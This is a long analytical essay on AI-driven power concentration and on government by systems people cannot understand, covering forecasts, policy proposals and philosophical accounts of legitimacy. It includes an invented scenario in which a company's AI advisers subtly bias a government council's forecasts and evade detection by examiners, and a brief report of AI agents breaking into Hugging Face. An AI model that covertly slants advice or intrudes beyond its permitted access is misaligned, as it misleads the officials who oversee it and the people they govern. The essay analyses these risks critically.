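Officials are exposed to biased advice because they see most of what they govern through briefings. A minister today can compare the finance ministry's forecast with those of the central bank, the opposition, a newspaper and a foreign government. If each of these five sources has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem and they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five get their analysis from the same AI model, the chance could be as high as 20%, and the minister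 would take their agreement as confirmation.

The profile mainly illustrates this view with an invented story about an American company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists, and its models improve very quickly. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake America, so it puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats, too few to win a vote on its own, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

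By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI. The merged company would control 60% of the computing power used for American AI systems. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States and cause an economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

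The council's AI systems all run on Apex's architecture and subtly favour Apex. Several groups might have been expected to find this out:

| | What they rely on | Why they miss the bias |
|---|---|---|
| **The president** | The council's economic models | The models share the bias |
| **Other council members** | Proposals, evaluations and briefings | Apex and Paradox systems come to write most proposals and assess the options, and their security rules determine what reaches members |
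| **Outside examiners** | Less advanced AI models | The technical traces are too subtle for these models to detect |
| **Citizens** | Personal AI advisers, news and social media | Most of the advisers are weaker Apex or Paradox models, which argue for the merger, and the companies' systems come to filter the news |

By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The executives of Apex and Paradox could now seize the council openly, but they don't need to, because a risk assessment or a recommendation is enough to bring each major decision into line with what they want.

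The president in this story apparently had the legal power to block the merger, but she gave up because of a forecast she could not check. Because the merger went ahead, no one could find out whether blocking it would have led to the predicted collapse. The legislature in the benefits example is in a similar position when it relies on the agents to estimate what a change in the law would do.

Apex succeeds in this scenario only if no employee talks to a reporter, no examiner has a model good enough to find the bias, and the government never buys a second opinion from a supplier outside the merger. China's developers were months behind in 2029 and their models would presumably not share the bias, but an American president would be unlikely to trust a Chinese model. Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised. She describes epistemic interference as the least studied of the three dynamics and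 doubts that it alone would produce extreme concentration.

She was also unsure how good AI would be at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues have since reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), that AI models out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This supports one step in the argument, but success at raising donations does not show that AI could persuade a legislator to ignore a threat to her own power.

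Hadshar sketched a version with less deception in an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. Voters elect whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, and they accept the arrangement because they are getting rich. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Voters might be able to find out who makes the decisions, but they would have little reason to try.

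### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The post, by a pseudonymous writer, appeared on the forum LessWrong on 26 November 2026 and links to Forethought's newsletter.

The figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially every kind of thinking, arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. The second assumption matters because a small group can rule through AI only if the AI obeys. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in September 2026 that companies that succeeded in controlling superintelligence would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

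A reader who wants an overall probability has to allow for the conditions. Someone who gave superintelligence this century a 60% chance, and solved alignment a 50% chance if it came, would multiply 0.6 by 0.5 by 0.23 and get about 7%. (The 60% and 50% are made up for the example, and the result leaves out any concentration of power that happens without superintelligence or without solved alignment.)

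Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. nonplus rates these lower mainly because a government can notice that one of its companies is gaining too much power and step in.

That reasoning conflicts with the Apex story, in which the government has the means to stop the company but cannot see why it should. If epistemic interference is plausible, the company routes should probably be rated higher than nonplus rates them, though there is less reason to do so if governments would keep independent sources of advice.

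The number is largely judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Splitting one large guess into smaller ones can expose inconsistencies and lets a reader see which step to dispute, but it adds no observations, and nonplus gives wide ranges around the figures. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no validated model or method behind them and that policymakers may mistake them for ordinary risk estimates. The paper is about the probability of human extinction, but its criticism applies equally well here.

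The 23% also depends on the cut-off of 25 people. A ruling class of 5,000 would not count, although almost everyone else would have lost their influence. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets no such number. It defines the outcome as a single actor or small group gaining enough power, including power over knowledge, to severely disempower a majority in a way that entrenches itself. More outcomes would probably meet that definition, so a forecaster who used it might well give a higher figure.

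### Would competition keep power spread out?

AI may never give anyone a decisive lead. The 80,000 Hours profile accepts that an intelligence explosion might not happen, or might end soon enough for others to catch up. If the cost of building a leading model mattered less and the cost of running it mattered more, many more companies could compete with the leaders. Customers would then get better and better models, which might narrow the differences between people. Fear that a misaligned AI might turn on him could also discourage a would-be ruler.

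In the same April 2026 issue that described the limits on Mythos, Mowshowitz judged that GPT-5.5 had made OpenAI competitive with Anthropic's best public model for the first time since late 2025. They were competing over models that anyone could buy, while Mythos remained available only to selected organisations. This competition benefits customers, but it does not necessarily give them access to the models that governments and a few favoured companies can use.

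Hadshar replies that society might well adapt but might not have time to. The people who hold power today, including voters and the press in democracies, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is happening, but epistemic interference might prevent them from finding out.

*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* goes much further. It argues that liberal democracy depends on no individual being able to do too much damage, and that whoever controls superintelligence can defeat any opposition, even if a democracy built the system. The argument holds if one group is far ahead of all the others, but it is much less convincing if several groups have systems of similar strength. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how large a lead one developer could gain and how long it would last.

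### Could some concentration make the world safer?

A single AI developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. A world with one dominant power would have no wars between great powers, and dangerous knowledge would be easier to guard if only one organisation had it. These benefits would matter a lot if the alternative were a catastrophe.

Hadshar doubts that the choice is so stark, because regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce the same dangers. She adds that a world already under one power might be free of races, but the contest to become that power could be the most reckless race of all, since everyone would know that the losers would end up under the winner's control. Some measures avoid the trade-off, such as checking an AI system for hidden goals, which helps against both a human conspirator and a misaligned AI. She concludes that nobody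 yet knows whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks on balance.

Hadshar is more skeptical of the idea that a tiny ruling group might govern well. People willing to seize power may have other bad traits, and good rulers would face no consequences if they became worse. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. AI could still make most people richer than today's richest, and rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents. But Hadshar expects such rule to be hard to reverse, and she gives weight to the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong.

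### Balancing power against power

In September 2026 Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, opened the team's blog with an essay on concentrated power. He says the views are his own. Like Hadshar, he starts from the fact that states have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. He thinks people could be losing power even while they go on voting as usual. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for constitutional limits that exist only on paper.

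Ball wants power to be balanced rather than spread as widely as possible. He argues that America's founders modelled their constitution on Newton's solar system, in which bodies of very different sizes hold one another in place. They accepted some concentration of power but tried to make rival ambitions check one another so that nobody could dominate. He thinks AI needs a similar balance, which would be missing if any malicious person could easily harm millions, or if one company or a few determined the basic shape of society. He also warns that decentralisation does not deal with AI systems that act outside their instructions, and cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

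His principles include keeping collective restrictions as narrow as possible, using law to strengthen individuals and small organisations, and making high-stakes AI actions traceable to a responsible person or organisation without ending anonymous use. He admits that these principles conflict. He states his aims but does not explain who would counterbalance the power of OpenAI, his employer.

### Proposals

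Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for government use of AI, supervise leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Hadshar also suggests training AI to obey the law, improving security inside AI companies, protecting whistleblowers, building data centres in democracies outside the United States, and developing AI tools that help people reason and coordinate.

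Giving several branches of government access to the best AI most directly addresses epistemic interference. If Congress in the Apex story had access to a model as capable as the council's, from an unrelated developer, its staff could have rerun the merger forecast and found that the two forecasts disagreed. A weaker model or a second copy of Apex's model would not have been enough. This proposal is in tension with the security case for restricting access. Hadshar's compromise is to share access widely when that is safe, and otherwise only with trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors.

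Closer government control of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. This is a serious drawback if nonplus is right that most of the risk involves a head of government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September 2026 that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could. He preferred some form of joint oversight by elected governments, which he said would take years to build. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes the interview, argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all.

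Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on any of this, and as of September 2025 the only public round of grants she had found was worth $4 million. She advises most readers to keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly for now, because publicity could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble in which each side grabs power for fear that the other will. Even safeguards that work may not last, because the officials and executives they restrain often have the authority to remove them.

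## The view that rule by systems people cannot understand is wrong even when it works well

In the Apex story, biased AI models misled the president. Suppose instead that the forecasts are unbiased and correct, no small group profits from them, and citizens end up safer and richer. Some philosophers think that government by systems nobody can understand would still wrong the people living under it. This is a moral claim, so measuring how well the systems perform cannot settle it. An obvious objection is that sensible people rely all the time on things they cannot understand.

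### When it is rational to believe what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explained why such reliance can be rational. He listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them but not for all, because "intellect is too small and life too short". He also doubted that he could ever follow the case for some of them, such as relativity, since he had struggled with first-year calculus.

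His answer was that people can have good reasons for a belief that are not evidence for it. Suppose a patient believes a diagnosis because a cardiologist has investigated it. The patient's reasons show that the cardiologist is competent, but they add nothing to the case for the diagnosis. He may have found her by asking his own doctor, who asked a colleague. This chain can be long, but it must end with someone who has the evidence. If it does, it is more rational for the patient to defer than to insist on judging for himself. He can raise objections, but only people with the cardiologist's training can tell whether they are sound.

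Hardwig lets laypeople withdraw this trust if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, will not admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. These faults matter less among experts, because other experts can test the argument itself and catch whoever is at fault. His account implies three conditions for trust: the expert is competent, the expert is honest, and peers can expose the error if the expert is not competent or not honest.

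An AI system could meet the first condition fairly easily. At the benefits agency, auditors can compare a sample of decisions with the statute and the payroll records, and a low error rate is a good reason to trust the rest. This differs from Hardwig's reason, because he identifies experts by their long and systematic inquiry, and the agents have mainly a record of results. A record supports trust only in decisions like those already checked, and only where somebody can recognise a right answer. An auditor can look up what the cleaner earned in February, but not whether a man who left his job to nurse his father had "good cause" to leave.

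The agents' honesty is harder to judge. They have no careers to protect, but they may favour the firm that built them, as Apex's models did. Laypeople can often guess at a human expert's motives, for example when they know that a surgeon earns a fee for each operation, but they have no such clue with a trained model.

The condition about peers is the least certain to hold. Other cardiologists can follow a cardiologist's reasons, but an auditor may see that an AI agent got a claim wrong and be unable to find out why, so she cannot tell which other claims have the same fault. A second AI system could examine the first, but it may miss the same things, like the minister's five sources when they all used one model.

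Deferring to an AI system can therefore be rational, at least where people can check its results. But Hardwig was writing about belief. The cleaner may reasonably believe that the agency decides 99 out of 100 claims correctly and still want to know what entitles it to stop her housing payment.

### Danaher's argument

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher separates two complaints about government by algorithm. One is that officials collect people's data without their knowledge, which is a matter of privacy. The other, which he thinks had received much less attention, is that people cannot understand how the systems work. He uses "algocracy" as a neutral word for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions and so shape what people in that system can do. This does not require a computer to seize power, because an official might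 still approve every decision but be in no position to disagree with any of them.

His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Reliance on these systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

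A procedure is legitimate, in this sense, if it has the right to exercise coercive power over people. Someone who thinks only results confer this right will reject the first premise. Danaher thinks results and procedures both matter. A court that treated witnesses cruelly would be illegitimate even if its verdicts were more accurate, and so would a respectful procedure that predictably led to terrible decisions. On this mixed view, the loss of comprehension counts against a procedure, though better outcomes can outweigh it.

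Danaher must also say how much people need to understand. A tax office might tell citizens only that its algorithm picks out the people most likely to evade tax. Danaher considers this too little, because a state that respects its citizens as equals must let them examine and dispute the factors it uses against them, though they do not need every technical detail. He does not say how much explanation between these two extremes is enough. This matters because most AI systems could meet a loose standard, while much existing tax law would fail a strict one.

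Danaher's example for the second premise is Amazon's warehouses, some of which store goods wherever an algorithm finds shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know that the company does this to save space and time, but none of them could find an order without directions from the machine. He fears that the same thing could happen in government through small steps, each making it faster and more accurate.

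Officials could choose systems that people can understand, though Danaher expects secrecy, machine learning and the interaction of many algorithms to get in the way, much as they do at the benefits agency. His premise is still too broad, because a benefits formula that a programmer has written out line by line is easier to understand than the habits of 1,000 caseworkers. The argument applies to systems that learn their own rules or interact in ways nobody planned, and governments can partly choose whether to use those.

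### Remedies and his doubts about them

Danaher rejects simply resisting these systems, because they do real good. An understaffed tax office can use them to find evasion that no official would notice, and the recovered tax pays for public services. They may also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation protects minorities from officials' prejudices, and that some of the majority's unease may come from losing a system biased in its favour. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build the same prejudices into the software, but he thinks it should be weighed. He then considers four ways to keep the systems and restore people's part in them.

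| Remedy | How it might help | Why Danaher doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human review** | Officials or courts examine automated decisions and can overrule them | Nobody can review a system that nobody can interpret. If experts can interpret it, everyone else depends on those experts |
| **Enhancement** | Drugs or implants improve people's reasoning, so that more of them can follow complex decisions | Modest improvements would not help anyone to follow a system that uses billions of data points |
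| **Watching the watchers** | Citizens record their dealings with officials and use the recordings as evidence | A recording does not reveal an algorithm's reasoning |
| **Personal AI assistants** | Each citizen has a system that interprets the government's systems | Large organisations hold the data, other people build the assistants, and users may just do as the assistants advise |

He had proposed the second remedy himself in an earlier paper. He thinks combining the first two might work if the law restricted governments to systems that the best-informed people could understand, and enhancement and education then brought everyone else up to that level. He is not optimistic, because governments and companies would resist the restriction, and enhancement technology might come too late or reach only the rich.

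The fourth remedy has become much more practical since Danaher wrote. The cleaner can now give her decision letter to a chatbot and ask what it means. But his doubt about deference still applies. He cites chess teams that pair a person with a computer, in which top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often. If appeals work the same way, the cleaner will do best by sending whatever the chatbot drafts. She would win more often and have more influence over her own case, but she might understand the benefits system no better.

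### Three reasons why it might be wrong

Danaher draws his first premise from theories on which legitimacy requires public reasons or participation. Other philosophers give different accounts of what people lose when they cannot understand or question those who govern them, and these accounts do not always imply that the same institutions are wrong.

On Philip Pettit's account, people are *dominated* when they are subject to a power that can interfere with them at will and unchecked, even if it never does. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the slave's comfort depends on the master's continued goodwill. If no court or legislature can force the director of the benefits agency to justify a change in the AI agents' instructions, claimants are dominated even while she treats them generously. But caseworkers could dominate claimants too,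 whenever nobody checked how they used their discretion. Replacing caseworkers with AI removes many small unchecked powers but leaves a large one at the top. Pettit also holds that only agents, including organised groups, can dominate people, and that a mere system cannot. On his account the cleaner's complaint is therefore against the people and institutions that deploy the software, unless the AI itself counts as an agent.

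A second account starts from the duty of those in power to explain themselves. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests within an institution. The cleaner needs to know that a late wage entry caused the trouble before she can correct the record or arrange her work to avoid a repeat. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) treats the duty as a public one, which requires that reasonably competent members of the community be able to establish that those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. An accurate letter to each claimant might satisfy Vredenburgh but not Lazar if nobody could say what the agents were doing across 10,000 decisions a day, while a thorough public audit might satisfy Lazar without helping the cleaner.

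David Estlund provides the third account, and Danaher modelled his own argument on it. Estlund worried about an argument that leads from democracy to *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. If good results make a government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, it seems those people should be in charge. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people may know better but denies that this gives them any right to rule. He argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to people with any reasonable point of view, and people could reasonably object to any proposed list of the wise. The experts might, for instance, share a bias that nobody has yet detected. The same objection applies to the choice of an AI system, because somebody has to decide which tests show that it makes the best decisions.

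Under Estlund's argument, the cleaner has little to complain about. A democratic legislature set the payments and can replace the agents, so the agency is using expertise to carry out the law. The argument would support a stronger objection if the legislature began to enact whatever the agents recommended because they forecast better than its members.

The three accounts give different verdicts on three possible versions of the agency:

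| Version of the agency | Domination | Duty to explain | Knowing better is no right to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director can change payments as she likes, and publishes her rules and reasons | **Wrong**: nobody can stop her | Largely met | Wrong if her expertise is her only claim to the power |
| Nobody can say why the agents decide as they do, but an independent tribunal can rehear any claim from scratch | Largely met | **Wrong**: neither claimants nor the public get the reasons | Met if the legislature chose the arrangement |
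| The agents choose the policies and explain them clearly, and the legislature has bound itself to accept their advice | Wrong if the legislature cannot take the power back | Largely met | **Wrong**: better forecasts have replaced consent |

Only the second account treats incomprehensibility as wrong in itself. For Pettit, it matters because people cannot control what they cannot understand, and a sufficiently powerful independent tribunal might make up for that. For Estlund, even a perfectly clear system could lack the right to rule. To answer all three complaints, a government would need reasons that people can follow, an outside body that can overrule the agency, and a legislature that makes its own choices.

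### Does AI destroy institutions?

Danaher is concerned mainly with the people a system governs, while Hartzog and Silbey (2026), two law professors at Boston University, look at the people who work inside it. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI, used as its designers intend, is "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field like law or medicine, which particular courts and hospitals put into practice. The article covers chatbots, predictive systems and automated decision systems, and describes three ways they damage institutions.

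First, AI systems undermine expertise. When one employee takes over from another, she learns the job from her predecessor and adapts it to new circumstances. An institution that gives the job to a machine loses this way of passing on knowledge, and the people it displaces lose practice. Hartzog and Silbey think the institution suffers even when the machine is right, because the staff become less skilled and the institution values them less. When the machine is wrong, someone has to find and repair the mistakes.

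Second, AI cuts short the process of making decisions. An insurer's software may reject a medical bill, and the patient learns only that she has to pay. Somebody made a moral choice about which treatments deserve cover, but it is hidden in the software, where neither patients nor staff can argue with it. Institutions also lose people who refuse to go along. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, declined to report an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be an error in the warning system. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that an AI system would take such a risk, since it has nothing at stake. They also claim that AI rarely produces truly original ideas. That claim depends on the abilities of particular systems and may soon be out of date, but the argument does not depend on it, because even a very inventive system could be unable to refuse an order.

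Third, AI isolates people from one another. People learn to handle disagreement by working with colleagues, and they get less practice when they work with flattering chatbots instead. In one study that the article cites, half of the people who received "workslop", meaning AI output that made more work for them, saw the colleague who sent it as less capable, and 42% saw that colleague as less trustworthy.

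Their discussion of the rule of law is closest to the benefits agency example. They imagine a taxpayer who gets a bill for $100,000 in back taxes. The tax office cannot say how its AI system arrived at the figure, but assumes the system is unbiased and makes no calculation errors. They also imagine a judge who imposes an unusually long sentence because an AI system has found the best balance between deterrence, rehabilitation and the other aims of punishment. They object that the government is using force without giving reasons, and that nobody can tell whether it would treat a similar person the same way. They add that categories such as "takes responsibility" require human judgement and a story about the particular case.

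These objections depend largely on how the system works. If the tax office's system listed the undeclared income, the taxpayer could dispute each item, and the first two objections would be much weaker. The third would still apply to the criminal sentence, but hardly to a sum of unpaid tax.

The article has drawn criticism for being too sweeping. In the abstract of his reply, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, argues that the article compares AI with institutions as they ought to be, when real ones often work differently. The agents at the benefits agency would compare badly with a wise and patient caseworker, but better with one who punished families he disliked. Perlman's other main comparison involves people who cannot afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to flawed AI help may be no help at all.

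Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both pieces for Jotwell, notes that Perlman drafted his reply with the help of Anthropic's Claude and that Perlman's school is enthusiastic about AI. These facts are a reason to read the reply carefully, but they do not settle the dispute. Horwitz thinks the two sides differ partly over method. Perlman wants to weigh costs and benefits one application at a time, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as asking for precaution because the loss would be catastrophic and irreversible. Horwitz himself has doubts about the cause. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire, because respect for institutional roles was declining long before chatbots.

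In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Gary Marcus praised the article but hoped its title would include the word "Generative", because he thought it was strongest as a critique of current approaches, not of every possible kind of AI. The narrower title would not quite fit the text, which also covers facial recognition and automated content moderation.

The evidence is much too weak to support the conclusion that AI destroys institutions. It includes press reports that a US drug regulator's AI assistant invents studies, the use of AI by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and research on how AI affects individual workers' thinking. These show that agencies can use AI badly and that people may lose skills. The conclusion needs evidence that compares similar agencies with and without AI, and none of this does.

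If Hartzog and Silbey are right, though, rule by systems people cannot understand may not keep working well. An agency whose staff no longer question its rules may perform well for several years and then fail to adapt when family life or the job market changes. An AI-run agency that kept adapting would disprove this prediction about performance, but Danaher's complaint would still apply to that agency.

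### Citizens never understood central banking either

Few voters can explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and many cannot complete a complicated tax return without help. If rule by systems people cannot understand is wrong, democracies seem to have been doing wrong for generations. Hartzog and Silbey themselves mention approvingly that financial institutions may steady the economy better when independent of electoral politics.

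Danaher largely accepts the comparison. He says dependence on experts may be a compromise between good results and good procedures, which societies should overcome if they can. He adds that AI could widen the gap between ordinary citizens and those who control the data. His position is consistent, but it makes his complaint less specific to AI. If central banks already fall short of legitimacy and hardly anyone wants to abolish them, an AI-run agency might be tolerable on the same terms.

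A stronger reply is that voters do not understand the central bank but other people do. Members of a rate-setting committee can give their reasons and disagree with one another. Outside economists can challenge them, newspapers can report the dispute, and a legislature can question the governor. Tax law is similar, because accountants and judges can follow it even if taxpayers cannot, so in both cases Hardwig's chain of trust ends with somebody who knows the reasons.

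Hardwig's own main example, a physics paper with 99 authors, shows that this need not be one person. The paper reported measurements of 47 rare particle events, and about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 working years between them just collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number, and none could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig suggested that perhaps only the community knows such a result. Large human bureaucracies also work like this. No official understands the whole of a tax office, but an inquiry can go from desk to desk and assemble an explanation.

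An inquiry into the benefits agents could fail for a different reason. It might recover every message and instruction, only to reach a trained model whose output nobody can explain, with nobody else to ask. This is the real difference between AI government and older kinds of expert government, and it applies only to systems that even specialists cannot understand.

People cannot always state their reasons either, and Danaher grants that experts may know more than they can explain. A caseworker might reject a claim because something about it felt wrong. A tribunal could at least question her and disregard her hunch, but she might offer reasons she thought of afterwards.

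It is sometimes acceptable to use something that nobody understands. Doctors gave patients aspirin for more than 70 years before pharmacologists explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. That was acceptable partly because trials and experience showed that it worked, and partly because patients could refuse it. People who claim benefits, however, cannot refuse a benefits agency's decision. The view is therefore strongest where a government coerces people or withholds something they need, and weak when applied to an opaque model that forecasts floods.

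This suggests a narrower rule than Danaher's. A government could use a system nobody understands to find things out, but not as its final reason for using force against someone. A tax office could let an opaque model choose whom to audit, and the auditor would then have to prove the debt from the taxpayer's own records. Danaher would probably not be fully satisfied, since an audit is itself a burden and the taxpayer could not find out why she was chosen. But the rule would deal with the worst part of the case Hartzog and Silbey imagine, where the system's output is the only proof of the debt.

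### If AI government saved many more lives

Suppose an AI-run health ministry prevents 20,000 more deaths a year than the best human ministry would, using methods no doctor can follow. Choosing the human ministry so that the public could understand health policy would mean accepting those deaths, which would be very hard to justify to the families.

Danaher's argument does not require anyone to say this. He concludes that opacity threatens legitimacy, and that people must weigh this threat against better outcomes and fairer treatment. He gives no method for weighing them, so two people could accept every step of his argument and still disagree about whether to keep the ministry. Someone who thought only procedures matter would have to reject the ministry, and that implication is one reason Danaher came to his mixed view.

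Pettit's account would require that citizens be able to switch the ministry off through courts and elections, but not that they do so. Estlund allows for some authority without actual consent, because he thinks that refusing consent is sometimes wrong. In his example, a flight attendant directs passengers after a crash, and a passenger who could help has no good reason to refuse her orders. The same argument could support the ministry's authority during an epidemic. It is less convincing in ordinary times, because the flight attendant's authority ends when the rescuers arrive, whereas a health ministry governs for decades.

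People could have both by letting the AI advise and ministers decide, if ministers mostly accepted good advice. If ministers often overruled it for reasons of their own, as the strong chess players did, some of the 20,000 would die. Keeping people in charge might then cause deaths every year, and defenders of this view should be willing to say how many they would accept.

The example also favours AI government because success is easier to check in this case than in most of politics. Registrars and statisticians outside the ministry can count deaths, so the public would have good evidence that the system works. No count can show whether a pension system is fair or a prison sentence is deserved. In those areas, people would have to trust the system's own reports of its success, as well as its methods.

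Even the count of deaths leaves out other harms. The ministry might have saved those lives by moving money away from hip replacements and care for the dying, which would leave other people in pain for years. Voters can have a view on that trade-off without understanding the ministry's models, but only if they know the ministry is making it.

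## The view that this dependence is ordinary and can be managed

Many people who study technology would find the AI-run health ministry less strange than the philosophers do. Few people could explain the power grid or payment network they use, but they can rely on these systems because others test, insure and regulate them, and can replace them when they fail. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in the 1940s how people can coordinate without understanding the whole. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known recent case for treating AI this way.

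### Acting on knowledge that nobody has in full

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. He was responding to Oskar Lange, who defended a form of market socialism. Hayek allowed that a panel of experts might be the best holders of scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. Other useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as the fact that a machine is idle or a ship is about to sail half empty. Officials lose this knowledge when they add it up into statistics.

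Hayek's main example is tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises. Tens of thousands of users then economise or switch to substitutes, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. He compared them to an engineer watching a few dials, and noted that people guided by prices "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do".

This is a good example of people living well under an arrangement they don't understand, but it supports only half of the view. Hayek wanted to leave the final decision to the "man on the spot", and he valued prices because they gave that person the little extra information he needed. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise still decides how much to buy. At the benefits agency, AI agents replaced the people on the spot, the caseworkers who knew the local employers. The cleaner also can't take her claim to a rival agency.

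Hayek's argument also counts against letting one AI system plan an economy, though how strongly depends on why the knowledge stays local. If the only difficulty is sending and processing it, better computers will help. But Hayek thought that others could use some of it only with the active cooperation of the person who had it, and more computing power would not change that.

### From invention to adoption

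When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that people can and should keep control of it as a tool, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a scientific breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is a minor technology. They offer this view as a description, a prediction and a recommendation at once. That makes it hard to test, because a government that handed control to AI would be ignoring the recommendation as well as contradicting the prediction.

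The argument starts with a distinction between inventions, products and the use of those products. Narayanan (2026) divides the process into four stages in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference.

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods**: researchers improve what models can do | Language models that can write code | Computing costs; researchers crowding around the same ideas |
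| **Products**: companies turn models into tools | Coding agents | Costly errors; know-how that nobody has written down |
| **Early adoption**: people learn to use the tools | Developers replace casual prompting with more careful methods | Habits and training |
| **Adaptation**: organisations and laws change around the tools | Perhaps separate software for every team | Rules and routines that many people must agree to change |

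People who hold this view usually compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, after owners had rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large gains to take decades as well.

They expect the slowest adoption where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas. Complicated models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,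 so its test results partly reflected doctors' own judgment.

If they are right, no country will have anything like the benefits agency for a long time, and people will be able to correct the early versions. But slowness alone does not rule out gradual disempowerment, which could happen over 50 years. *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects does not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

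### How the claims about speed have fared

The figures that Narayanan and Kapoor first relied on are now old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its slower "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those models were released. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

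Software has since moved much faster. The computer scientist Cal Newport surveyed more than 300 developers for *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, and most described a shift from writing code to instructing AI agents, at a speed he called stunning. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that this will not put the profession out of work. Narayanan estimates in his keynote that coding and debugging were about a third of the job, and the rest included deciding what to build and answering for the result. If AI did that third instantly, an engineer could produce at most one and a half times as much. This limit rests on a rough estimate, and it assumes that engineers still do the other two thirds themselves and take as long over it as before.

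The slow improvement in reliability is better evidence for their side. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them, and the benchmarks his team examined gave both kinds of agent the same score. An agency could safely give the first kind the tasks it always gets right, but the second kind has no such tasks. Narayanan concludes that an agent can for now do only two of three things: be general-purpose, work in high-stakes settings, or run without people. The benefits agents in the invented example would need to do all three.

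The evidence on jobs is less consistent. In April 2025 Narayanan and his co-author named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. In July 2026 Narayanan said that translators' employment had stayed more or less stable and used this as evidence that AI creates demand for human work, but he did not explain why this differed from the earlier claim.

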